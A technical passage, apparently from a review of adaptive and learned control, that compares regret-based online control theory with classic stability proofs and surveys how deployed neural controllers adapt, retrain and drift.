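where w is a disturbance of bounded size. The controller knows A and B, measures the whole state x, and starts with a fixed gain K that already stabilises the plant. At each step it does the following.

1. It recovers the latest disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state: w = x(next) − Ax − Bu.

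2. It applies the input u = −Kx + M₁w₁ + M₂w₂ + … + M_H w_H, where w₁ is the latest recovered disturbance, w₂ the one before it, and so on. The weights M are the only parameters that adapt.

3. It calculates a surrogate cost, which is what the present step would have cost if the current weights had been in use throughout the recent past, starting from a state of zero.

4. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the surrogate cost, then projects them onto a set in which older disturbances have smaller weights.

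Suppose the scalar plant x(next) = 1.2x + u + w has K = 0.7, a single weight M, the cost x² and a disturbance w that is always 1. With M = 0, the state settles at 2. The surrogate cost is 4(1 + M)², so its slope at M = 0 is 8, and a gradient step with step size 0.01 moves M to −0.08. Over many steps M approaches −1, where the controller cancels the disturbance and x goes to zero.

The surrogate is accurate for two reasons. First, the fixed gain makes old effects decay. In this example they halve at each step, so after 20 steps an effect has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. Second, the surrogate treats the weights as constant, which causes little error because the step size is proportional to 1/√T and the weights therefore change slowly. Averaging theory relied on a similar separation between fast signals and slow parameters.

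Adapting K directly would be harder because the state depends on powers of 1.2 − K, and the cost may have several local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. But the state is linear in the weights M, so any convex cost of the state and input is also convex in M. Adapting M instead of K loses little, since suitable weights can closely imitate any fixed linear controller in the comparison class. In the example, the weights −0.3, −0.06, −0.012 and so on would imitate a gain of 1.

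Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret against the best such controller grows no faster than √T log T. In the proof, they also bound the state at every step, independently of the regret bound. In the example, if M stays between −1 and 1 and the disturbance never exceeds 1, x never exceeds 4, however badly the weights are chosen.

This algorithm's stability therefore comes from the fixed gain, the projection and the exact model. In MRAC, the adapted parameters are feedback gains, and the loop can become unstable if they drift. In this algorithm, the weights multiply disturbances that come from outside the loop, so they cannot affect the loop's stability as long as the model is exact.

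The learner can start without knowing the plant. The method in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) first explores to estimate A and B, then runs the same kind of algorithm on the estimated plant, treating any remaining model error as part of the disturbance. The estimates must be accurate enough that a controller which stabilises either the true or the estimated plant also stabilises the other.

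### One bad moment in a million

A controller can satisfy a regret bound and still let its state stray far. Suppose the cost at each step is x², where x is the state, and the regret over T = 1,000,000 steps is at most √T = 1,000, ignoring constants. If the learner matches the best policy at every step but one, that step can cost 1,000, so x can reach about 32. This is a large excursion if typical disturbances have size 1, but it adds only 0.001 to the average cost per step.

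A more gradual burst has to peak a little lower to stay within the allowance. If x doubles at each step until it peaks and then halves at each step, the total cost is 5/3 of the cost at the peak, so the peak can reach about 24.

The allowance depends on how fast regret may grow.

| Growth of regret | Regret after a million steps | Largest single excursion |
|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | 3.7 |
| √T | 1,000 | 32 |
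| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 100 |
| √T log T | 13,800 | 118 |

*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) shows that regret can grow logarithmically under arbitrary disturbances if the plant and its quadratic costs are known. When the learner must first identify the plant, early methods achieved T^(2/3) regret, and *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020) improved this to roughly √T. These methods still start with a stabilising controller.

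Excursions can exceed the figures in the table, because regret is usually measured against the best fixed controller and a controller that adapts may do better than that. If its loss is 0.01 lower per step for a million steps, an excursion can add another 10,000 units of loss without breaking the regret bound. Under √T regret, a single excursion could then reach about 105.

Excursions can even grow forever. Consider the plant x(next) = u without disturbances, and a controller that sets x² to 2ⁿ at step 4ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and holds x at zero at all other steps. At step 4¹⁰, or about a million, x reaches 32, and the total cost so far, the sum of x², is 2,046, about twice √T. The regret never exceeds 2√T and the average cost goes to zero, but x has no upper bound.

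No sensible designer would build an algorithm to do this, but an adaptive loop could produce something similar by bursting, if its quiet periods got longer while its bursts got larger. A √T regret bound would not rule this out, so a safety argument needs a separate bound on the state, like the one Agarwal and colleagues prove.

### When bounded regret does imply stability

Nonhoff and Müller (2022) use a stricter measure of regret in *On the relation between dynamic regret and closed-loop stability*. At each step, they compare the learner's cost with that of the best resting point for the current cost function. This is a form of dynamic regret, in which the benchmark can change over time. They assume the plant is known and has no disturbances, but they let the cost function change without warning, as energy prices do.

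They call dynamic regret bounded if, for every sequence of cost functions and any run length,

regret ≤ C + C′ × (total distance moved by the best resting point and its input)

with constants C and C′ that don't depend on the length of the run. If the cost function stays the same, the distance is zero and the regret can never exceed C. Under mild conditions, they prove that the best resting point is then globally asymptotically stable. This means that the loop converges to it from any start, and that starting close to it keeps the loop close.

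The proof uses regret as a Lyapunov function. Let V be all the regret that the loop will accumulate from now on.

1. V is finite, because total regret is at most C.

2. V is zero at the best resting point and positive elsewhere, because every other state or input costs more.

3. After each step, the regret from that step is in the past, so V falls by exactly that amount.

4. The regret still to come shrinks to zero, and so the loop must approach the resting point.

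The state here includes the controller's memory. A badly initialised algorithm may first push the plant away from its target, even if the plant started there.

This proof fails for √T regret because V would be infinite at the first step. Persistent disturbances cause the same problem. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization and a Reference Governor* (2026) extends the bound to plants with disturbances by adding a term proportional to the sum of their sizes. For a disturbance that always has size 0.1, this sum reaches 100,000 after a million steps. If the disturbances die out fast enough for the sum to be finite, the bound returns to its earlier form.

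A stable loop can still have unbounded regret. Nonhoff and Müller give an example with the plant x(next) = x + u. Their controller moves x towards the target θ more and more slowly, so that after t steps the distance is 1/t of its starting value. The loop is globally asymptotically stable. But suppose the cost at each step is the distance to the target, and the loop starts at a distance of 1. The starting point adds 1 to the total cost, and the later steps add 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on, a sum that grows without limit. The total passes 15 within a million steps.

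A faster controller, under which the distance shrinks as 1/t², has bounded regret as long as the cost function doesn't change too often. More generally, they prove that stability is enough for bounded regret if the sum of the distances is finite and proportional to the starting distance, and the inputs and costs meet some conditions. Ordinary linear feedback meets the requirement on the distances because it converges exponentially. The limit on how often the cost changes is needed because each change may cause an overshoot, and frequent overshoots could build up.

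The counterexample depends on how one measures cost. If the cost were the squared distance, the slow controller's total cost would be finite. The controller therefore fails only by being slow, and an engineer might not consider that a failure.

For a fixed linear controller, even a regret bound that grows linearly with the number of steps T is enough to prove stability, provided it holds for every bounded disturbance. Consider the closed loop x(next) = cx + w, with w between −1 and 1 and the cost x². If c = 1, a constant disturbance of 1 makes x grow by one at each step, and the total cost grows as T³/3. If c is larger, the cost grows exponentially. If c is strictly between −1 and 1, x stays bounded, so the cost grows at most in proportion to T. A linear regret bound therefore excludes every unstable c.

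The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for an adaptive controller. A linear regret bound implies that x² at step T is at most a constant times T, which still allows x to grow as √T. The argument for fixed controllers works because an unstable c stays unstable, and a suitable disturbance will expose it. An adaptive controller, however, can be stable for most of a run and unstable for a short part of it.

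### Disturbances that react

Policy regret compares a controller with an alternative, assuming that both would face the same disturbances. This makes sense for wind, which the controller doesn't affect. It makes less sense for disturbances from a neighbouring controller or unmodeled dynamics, because both respond to what the controller does.

The scalar example shows how a model error can turn into a reacting disturbance. (These numbers are calculated from the equations and come from no published study.) Suppose the real input is 60 per cent stronger than the model assumes:

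x(next) = 1.2x + 1.6u + w

With M = 0, the fixed gain of 0.7 handles this easily, and deviations shrink to 8 per cent of their size at each step. But the controller still subtracts the old model's prediction, so the disturbance it recovers is w + 0.6u, which includes part of its own input. This makes the weight M part of the feedback, and the loop is unstable if M falls below −0.82.

A constant disturbance still pushes M towards −1, where the model predicts perfect cancellation. Once M falls below −0.82, x swings above and below its resting value by increasing amounts. If M reached −1, each swing would be 15 per cent larger than the last. As the swings grow, the recovered disturbance alternates in sign. The surrogate cost for an alternating disturbance is lowest at M = +1, so gradient descent moves M back up. This is the same cycle as in the earlier examples of bursting.

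Learning has also reduced the loop's margin for error in the model. With M = 0, the loop remains stable if the input is up to 3.1 times as strong as in the model, but the limit falls to 1.5 times with M = −1, the weight that works best on the assumed plant.

Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021) directly study disturbances that react to the state in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, and cite Rohrs's work as evidence that such disturbances matter. Part of their disturbance can depend on past states in any way, as long as its total size up to each moment is at most h times that of the state. They ask how large h can be while the loop's gain stays finite, where the gain is the ratio of the state's total size to that of the external disturbances.

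The standard tool for such questions is the small-gain theorem. A loop's gain is the most it can amplify a disturbance. If the disturbance also reacts to the state, the gain times the disturbance's size relative to the state must stay below one, or the state and the disturbance could keep enlarging each other. The loop x(next) = 0.5x + w has a gain of two, so it tolerates a reacting disturbance that stays below half the size of the state. A controller that starts without knowing the plant may have an enormous gain, because the state can grow while it learns. In the worst case this gain increases exponentially with the number of state variables d, so the theorem guarantees almost no tolerance when d is large.

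Chen and colleagues design a controller that tolerates h up to 1/(12√d). This limit is about 0.08 for one state variable and 0.04 for four, and it doesn't depend on how uncertain A is. The gain still grows exponentially with d, so the loop can remain stable but perform very badly while learning. The result also requires an independent input for every state variable.

It does not cover the actuator lag that destabilised the earlier examples. The reacting disturbance must be zero as long as the state has been zero. An actuator lag violates this condition because the first input's effect differs from its effect in the model before the state has moved.

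### Starting without a stabilising controller

The algorithms above mostly begin with a gain that already works. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, remove this assumption. Their learner gets a single run, without a simulator or a chance to reset the plant. It first identifies A and B by applying large inputs, then computes a stabilising controller from the estimates and lets the state die down, and finally runs an online control algorithm. The regret is at most about

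2^(L log L) + T^(2/3)

up to constants and factors that are polynomial in L. Here L measures the size of the problem and includes the number of state variables and the difficulty of controlling them. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a start-up cost exponential in L, even if there are no disturbances.

As a rough example of where the exponential comes from, suppose the learner tests one direction per step, and the state doubles at each step until the learner has tested every direction in which it can move. With 10 directions the state grows about a thousandfold, and with 20 about a millionfold. The inputs must grow too, or the learner could not detect their effect against the growing state.

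In the formulas of Chen, Ghai and colleagues, the first four test inputs for a plant with four state variables grow by a factor of at least 384 at each step, even under their mildest assumptions. The fourth is therefore more than 50 million times as large as the first. They chose these values to make a proof work, and a practical method might need far smaller inputs, but the lower bound of Chen and Hazan means that some plants will always be this difficult.

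The start-up cost is a constant in a regret bound, so its share of the average cost shrinks to zero as the time horizon T grows, and the average still approaches that of the best policy. A real plant would break long before the average improved. The global theorems of 1980 had a similar weakness, since they guaranteed bounded signals without limiting how large the signals could become.

### When the model class is wrong

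The regret results so far mostly assume that some setting of the learner's model matches the plant. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) covers the case where none does. Its learner describes the plant as a weighted sum of a few known matrices, for example ones learned beforehand from similar machines, and estimates only the weights. This requires less data than estimating A and B from scratch. But if the true plant is not such a sum, some error remains however much data the learner collects.

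Let δ be the distance between the assumed set of models and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ordinary operation supplies enough excitation to identify the weights, expected regret is at most about

log²T + δ²T

up to constants. If the learner has to add exploration noise, the bound is about

log²T + √T log T + √δ·T

The last term is much larger in this case because the theorem requires the noise variance to stay above a level proportional to √δ, and this noise adds to the cost at every step.

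With δ = 0.05, the coefficient of T is 0.0025 without added exploration and 0.22 with it. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, an error of 0.05 was enough to make the exploring learner quickly fall behind one that estimated everything from scratch. Without added exploration, learners with errors of 0.1 to 0.2 started far ahead and fell behind only later.

Lee and colleagues also learned a set of matrices from 1,200-step records of five related carts. This reduced the unknowns from 20 to 5, with an error of about 0.2. Regret was again lower at first but higher in the long run. They suggest the learner could also estimate the full plant in the background and switch to that model once it is more accurate.

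Regret that grows in proportion to T does not mean that the loop is unstable. A controller with a slightly wrong gain adds a little regret at every step. However, the theorem's bound allows occasional bursts as well as this harmless regret. With δ = 0.2 and constants ignored, δ²T allows 40,000 units of regret over a million steps, enough for a single excursion of 200.

Stability again comes from other parts of the design. The learner starts with a stabilising controller, the model error must be small, and a monitor switches permanently back to the initial controller if the state or the new gain becomes too large. Rohrs and colleagues had asked for this kind of backup. But the theorem's threshold for the state is extremely high. For a plant with one state variable and one input, over a million steps, it is at least 2,100 times the standard deviation of the noise. Lee and colleagues call their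 requirements on the model error and the initial learning period "quite stringent", and their simulations use values that violate them.

Expected regret can stay low despite such an event because it averages over possible runs as well as over time. An excursion of 2,100 adds about 4.4 million to that run's regret. If it happened in one run out of 10,000, it would add only about 440 to the expected regret, which is less than √T for a million steps (1,000).

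Their kind of model error is also narrower than the one in Rohrs's simulations. The real plant is still linear, the learner measures its whole state, and the disturbances are random and independent. A hidden actuator would add a state variable that the learner doesn't measure.

### Compared with the proofs of 1980

| | Stability proofs of 1978–1980 | Online nonstochastic control, standard form |
|---|---|---|
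| Controller at the start | Need not stabilise the plant | Must stabilise the plant |
| Measurements | Input and output | Whole state |
| Knowledge of the plant | Relative degree, bound on the order, sign of the gain | Exact linear model, or one the learner can identify |
| Disturbances | None | Any bounded sequence that does not react |
| Unmodeled dynamics | None | None |
| Guarantee | Bounded signals, and error goes to zero | Total cost close to that of the best fixed policy |

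The newer theory assumes more about the controller and the measurements, which lets it handle disturbances and removes one of the failures in Rohrs's work. In a scalar plant with coefficient a, a constant sensor offset d only adds a constant, (1 − a)d, to the recovered disturbance. The weights stay within their allowed set and the feedback gain doesn't change, so the loop cannot drift into instability. In the two-variable plant of Ioannou and Kokotovic, by contrast, an offset of 0.1 destabilised the loop in 12 minutes.

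The theory still does not cover an unmodeled lag. A learner that uses the simple model would treat the lag's effects as a disturbance and try to cancel them, even though its own inputs caused them.

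## Which learned controllers keep adapting after deployment?

The regret guarantees apply to controllers that change while they run, but many neural-network controllers are frozen. After training, engineers copy the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, onto the machine and leave them unchanged. An online-adapting controller keeps updating its weights or parameters from live data. Other controllers have fixed weights but also a memory, and some operators periodically retrain a frozen controller and release a new version.

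In the failures around 1980, a quantity inside the controller changed too much or too fast. The table therefore groups learned controllers by what changes after deployment.

| Type of controller | What carries the adaptation | Bounded by construction? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, no memory | Nothing | Nothing to bound | Does not adapt |
| Frozen weights with memory | Stored measurements or a hidden state | Usually | Milliseconds to seconds |
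| Small layer adapted online | The weights of that layer | Only with leakage, projection or similar | As fast as the feedback loop |
| All weights adapted online | Every weight in the network | Only with leakage, projection or similar | Every control step to every few seconds |
| Periodic retraining | Logged data and the released weights | No, but tests can block a release | Hours to months |

### Frozen weights without memory

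Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a network that turns current conditions, such as air temperature and server load, into an airflow target. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The engineers used a physics simulator because they thought that learning on a live data centre might overheat the servers. Starting from recorded situations, the training procedure tries many airflow settings, keeps those with the best reward and fits the network to them.

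The result is a fixed nonlinear controller. Its parameters cannot drift, so the same readings will produce the same airflow next year as today, but it also cannot adjust if the fans wear out.

Engineers can train such a policy (the learned rule that chooses actions) to tolerate variation, but this has a drawback. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) point out in *RAPTOR* that a memoryless policy for many different quadrotors must be cautious enough for the least capable one, even when it is flying an agile one. The fixed gain of 6 that stabilised the scalar plant for every a from 1 to 4 was a similar compromise.

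### Frozen weights with memory

A network with memory can identify the plant it is controlling, and use that information, without changing its weights. Suppose the plant is x(next) = ax + u, with a unknown. If x was 2, the input u was −1 and the next x is 1.4, then a must be 1.2.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*, 2021), a controller for legged robots, is an influential early example of a learned controller that adapts after deployment. Its base policy chooses an action from the robot's state, its previous action and a short list of numbers, z, that summarises conditions such as payload and friction. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

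1. The simulator supplies the true conditions, and an encoder compresses them into z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together.

2. A second network, the adaptation module, receives only recent states and actions, which a real robot can measure. Training adjusts this module until its estimate of z matches the encoder's.

On the real robot, both networks have fixed weights. If someone adds a load, the robot moves differently, the estimate of z changes, and the base policy outputs different actions.

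Newer systems have no separate encoder. Eschmann and colleagues trained a memoryless policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one network to imitate all 1,000 policies. This network is recurrent, meaning it carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. It has only 2,084 parameters and adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor within milliseconds.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) uses a transformer, which draws on a stored window of past measurements. With six layers, it can use information from up to about 18 seconds earlier, whereas previous walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds of history. The memory is kept after a fall, so the robot can walk differently on its next attempt.

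This kind of memory is usually bounded. A window discards old data, so errors cannot accumulate in it forever. In a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent layer, every number in the hidden state stays between −1 and 1.

But a bounded memory does not guarantee a stable loop. The controller from the six-step proof also has fixed formulas, u = −Kx and K' = γx², and K is its memory. A recurrent policy has the same structure:

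h(next) = F(h, x), u = G(h, x)

Here h is the hidden state, and F and G are fixed functions found by training. The limits on h act rather like projection, but nobody chose them to make the loop stable for every allowed h. A controller with memory can therefore be adaptive in the sense that matters for stability, even though its weights never change.

### A small layer that adapts online

Neural-Fly, a drone controller for strong winds, comes from *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). It models the aerodynamic force as

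a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

A neural network computes the features φ from the drone's state. The network's weights stay fixed in flight because training has made the features useful in any wind. Only the coefficients, a, adapt to the current wind.

*Meta-Learning-Based Robust Adaptive Flight Control Under Uncertain Wind Conditions* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the work, explains this division. Deep networks are often too slow to update on board, but a model that is linear in its parameters can update as fast as the feedback loop.

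Suppose the features are 0.5 and 2 and their coefficients are 1 and 0.3, so the predicted force is 1.1 newtons. If the measured force is 1.5 newtons, the prediction error is 0.4. A gradient step with an adaptation gain of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the first coefficient and 0.08 to the second, which raises the prediction to 1.27. Neural-Fly's adaptive law uses both the prediction error and the tracking error, which is called composite adaptation.

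This is conventional adaptive control with learned features. The earlier theory of excitation and Lyapunov functions applies, provided the features can represent the real force well enough. The linear formula does not limit the coefficients, so the law needs one of the standard repairs, such as the leakage in Neural-Fly's law.

Later work allows more choice in which part of the network to adapt. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the layer that can best compensate for an actuator fault and adapts only that layer. Its proof assumes that ideal weights exist for the chosen layer, much as the 1980 proofs assumed that an ideal controller setting existed.

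Other systems change their weights only temporarily. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe robot policies in which gradient descent changes a few layers during operation and the robot later discards the changes. This prevents drift from carrying over between runs, but the weights can still drift during a run.

### All weights adapting online

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a whole policy on a walking robot. Its method, TEMPO, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning that trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Engineers often discard the critic after training, but TEMPO keeps it because a deployed robot receives no reward signal.

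1. The robot stores about 16,000 observations, preferring those for which the critic predicts little reward.

2. Every 128 control steps, or about 2.6 seconds on their four-legged robot, it draws 2,000 of these observations, favouring the worst ones.

3. It moves all the actor's weights a small step in the direction that raises the critic's predictions. An additional term favours actions for which the prediction is less certain, to counteract overconfidence.

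4. The critic stays frozen.

TEMPO uses Adam with a step size of 5 millionths. Adam is a version of gradient descent that divides each step by a measure of recent gradient size, so a weight typically moves by no more than about the step size per update. The four minutes of adaptation on the real robot allowed time for about 94 updates, enough to move a weight by roughly 0.0005.

Dividing by the gradient size works like normalisation, but it also enlarges small gradients, so a weak, persistent error can move the weights about as fast as a strong one. The rule has no leakage or projection. If every update went in the same direction, a year of continuous walking could move a weight by about 60, far more than the size of a typical weight in such a network.

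TEMPO also cannot directly measure whether it is improving. It relies on the critic's prediction, which may be wrong in conditions that differ from training. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that the prediction was still useful in their tests. They also added TEMPO to Rapid Motor Adaptation, so one controller can have both a memory and changing weights.

A different line of research derives the weight updates from a Lyapunov function. This is harder for a deep network than for a single layer, because weights in successive layers multiply one another. Take a network whose output is w₁w₂x, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between the ideal weights and the current ones. The output error is

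(w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂)x

where w₁ and w₂ are the current weights. An adaptive law can cancel the effect of the first two terms in the proof, as the six-step proof did with K, but the product δ₁δ₂ remains. It is 0.01 when both weights are off by 0.1, and 4 when both are off by 2. A proof therefore has to limit the weight errors or treat the remainder as a disturbance.

*Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024) extends Neural-Fly by pretraining a network and then adapting all its layers in flight. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) needs no pretraining and adds random exploration to the updates, with less exploration as learning progresses. It gives a probabilistic guarantee that tracking and parameter errors stay bounded. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies the method to transformers.

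### Retraining on logged data

A deployed controller can be retrained as often as once a day. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at a university and a commercial complex. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings for a water-chilling plant, such as temperature targets and which machines to run.

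1. It sampled 100,000 combinations of settings within fixed limits.

2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 quantities that also had limits. The controller discarded combinations likely to break a limit.

3. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it favoured uncertain combinations instead, to gain information, which is a form of dual control.

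The networks were retrained each day on all the data so far. The weights had no explicit bound, but the limits on the settings still applied, and the building's ordinary control system checked each action. Luo and colleagues describe the daily cycle as essentially a form of policy iteration on the real system, which means repeatedly evaluating the current policy and improving it.

### What operators disclose

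Luo and colleagues documented exactly when the weights changed, which is unusual. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they ran two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting deployment.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the improvement in cooling efficiency at Google's own data centres rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months as training data accumulated. This implies retraining, but the paper gives no schedule for it. The survey does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. Luo and colleagues partly answer that doubt by describing their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

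Meta reports in *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) that it has extended its method to its air-cooled data centres. It does not say in either of its accounts whether the weights change in service or how often it retrains them.

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes a learned policy that works with a conventional controller on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. When a test robot falls, engineers try to reproduce the fall in simulation, then use it to retrain or test the policy. Customers receive the new policy in a software update. The company describes no learning on customers' robots, though it doesn't explicitly say that the weights stay fixed between updates.

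Driverless cars follow a similar cycle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that finds poor driving in the logs and generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo tests the retrained system in simulation and deploys it only after a safety review. This too implies that the weights stay fixed between releases, though Waymo doesn't state this.

A learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes training on a simulator, though it calls the model "self-learning". A new version entered service in April 2022, and engineers were building another, with the existing one as a fallback. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports more than four years of routine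 use within rule-based limits. Neither account states whether the weights change between versions.

Yokogawa (2025) also reports several coordinated learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It says they were trained on a simulator, but not whether they continue to adapt. That omission matters more at Fadhili because each controller's behaviour may affect the others.

Google Research's *Green Light* models traffic and recommends new traffic signal timings to cities. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* reports that city engineers implement the recommendations and that 114 intersections in Boston participate. The model therefore does not change the signals without an engineer's decision.

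The evidence for power grids is weaker. The deployments in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) include cooling systems in data centres and commercial buildings. These systems consume electricity, so their use does not show whether grid operators use learned controllers that adapt in service.

None of these operators describes a commercial machine that changes its own weights between releases. The controllers above that adapt fully online come from research. Zhang and Deng's survey of robotics similarly finds that robots generally keep their weights frozen as parts wear and payloads change, although some fleets send back experience and receive a retrained policy within hours. People still decide when an update is warranted and verify that it is an improvement.

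### Retraining as slow adaptation

A series of frozen releases is still an adaptive loop, because each version affects the data used to train the next. The size of the change in each release acts as the adaptation gain, and logging, training and testing add a delay.

Suppose a robot arm always stops 10 millimetres past its target, and each release subtracts the average error in a log. (The numbers in this example and the next are calculated and come from no published study.)

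| Log used for the correction | Share of the error corrected | Error in successive releases (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Current release | All | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Previous release | All | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| Previous release | Half | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 |

If the data are one release old, correcting the full measured error makes the error oscillate forever, because an earlier release has already changed it. If each release corrects any smaller share, the error eventually shrinks toward zero. If the data are two releases old, the share must be below 0.62.

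A team can avoid this by recording what each version did. The networks of Luo and colleagues take the controller's settings as inputs, so old logs remain good evidence of how the chillers respond. Luo and colleagues also train the networks on all past data, which makes the model steadier but slower to follow change, since after 300 days of logs, one more day is only about 0.3% of the data.

Slow releases have a major advantage over continuous adaptation because engineers can test each version as a fixed controller, and the machine settles into its new behaviour long before the next change, as averaging theory requires. But a test before release can give the wrong result if the surroundings respond to the new version. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the recorded vehicles do not react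 to the car, so Waymo uses simulated traffic that does. If other road users change their habits because of the new release, however, engineers can see this only in later logs.

Those surroundings may include another retrained system. Suppose two plants share a cooling load of 100 kilowatts, and each new release of a plant's controller supplies whatever the other plant left uncovered in the last log. Both plants start at 60 kilowatts. Each log shows the other plant supplying 60, so both new releases supply 40, and the building gets too warm. The next releases return to 60, and the cycle repeats, even though each release fits its training data perfectly and neither controller changes its weights while it runs.

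The outcome depends on the release schedule and the training data. If only the first plant updates, it drops to 40, the second stays at 60, and together they meet the load. If both update together but train on the average of all their logs, they go from 60 to 40 and then settle at 50. Two operators could therefore create or remove the oscillation without changing the learning algorithm.

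## Do online neural controllers repeat the old failures?

Neural controllers that change their weights while they run can repeat several of the old failures. If only the last layer of the network adapts, the adaptive law is essentially the one from the six-step proof with more parameters, and the weights can drift for the same reason. The theory for adapting every layer is newer, but its best-known theorems again leave out actuator lag. Networks also have problems of their own, such as forgetting.

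### Adapting the last layer

Suppose the plant is x' = f(x) + u, where f is an unknown function. The network's hidden layers turn x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer adds these up with weights w. Even the best weights leave some approximation error δ(x), so

f(x) = w·φ(x) + δ(x)

The controller uses estimated weights ŵ in place of w:

u = −kx − ŵ·φ(x), with ŵ' = γxφ(x)

The usual energy function V is x²/2 plus the squared weight error divided by 2γ. The unknown weights cancel in its derivative, leaving V' = −kx² + xδ, where δ is the network's approximation error. A disturbance d gave the same expression, with d in place of δ. The network's own inaccuracy therefore acts as a persistent disturbance, so the weights can drift even without wind, noise or a sensor fault.

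A single neuron is enough to show this. (The numbers in this example are calculated from the equations and come from no published study.) Take the two-variable plant with a = 4 and μ = 0.05, and let

u = −7y − θ tanh(y), with θ' = 5y tanh(y)

For small y, tanh(y) is almost equal to y, so the weight θ adds to the feedback gain of 7. When a constant force of 0.4 pushes on the plant, a small error remains, because the neuron's output is zero when y is zero and so it cannot represent a constant force. The weight grows until the total gain passes 16, which takes about 12 minutes, as it did for the old law with a sensor offset of 0.1. The loop then oscillates, and the oscillation and the weight each make the other grow.

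Adding a bias, which is a weight on a constant signal, would let the network cancel this force and stop the drift. A larger network can remove more of the error, but a varying force that its features cannot match would still cause drift.

The standard repairs modify this law much as they did the old one. Leakage subtracts σŵ from the right-hand side. A dead zone sets that side to zero while |x| is below D/k, where D is the largest possible approximation error. Projection keeps ŵ within a chosen set.

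Zhao and Farrell use all three in *Localized Adaptive Bounds for Online Approximation Based Control*. They note that without the dead zone, the parameters could drift and stability would not be guaranteed. Their projection keeps the estimated effect of the input away from zero because the controller divides by that estimate, as in the earlier example of extreme bursting.

Zhao and Farrell's design also deals with a problem that an ordinary disturbance does not cause. A network approximates a function well only over a limited region, so δ may be small inside the region and enormous outside it. A proof that assumes a small δ must also show that the state stays in the region. Their design switches the network off outside the region and uses a strong fixed correction to push the state back. This correction requires known bounds on the unknown functions outside the region, so the designer still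 needs a controller that works without learning.

Leakage has another drawback in a network. If each feature is active only in a small part of the region, most of the weights are idle at any moment, but ordinary leakage acts on all of them. With σ = 0.06 per second, an idle weight loses 97 per cent of its value in a minute. Zhao and Farrell therefore multiply the leakage on each parameter by that parameter's own feature, so that the leakage stops when the plant is outside the part of the region where the feature is active. They apply this to the parameters that estimate how large the approximation error may be.

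### Adapting every layer

Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida has derived adaptive laws for all the layers of a deep network. Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, use the law

θ̂' = ΓJᵀe

where θ̂ contains every weight in the network, e is the tracking error and Γ is the adaptation gain. J contains the rates at which the network's output changes with each weight. For a last-layer weight this rate is just the feature φ, so the one-layer law is a special case.

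In a network with several layers, J depends on the weights, which makes the speed of adaptation hard to control. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, point out that a network with output w₁w₀x computes the same function if one weight doubles and the other halves. Weights of 1 and 1 therefore give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. But under a gradient law, the product w₁w₀ changes at a speed proportional to w₀² + w₁², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Two networks with identical outputs and the same Γ can therefore adapt at speeds that differ by a factor of about 50. In the old loops, changing the adaptation gain by that much could determine whether the loop was stable.

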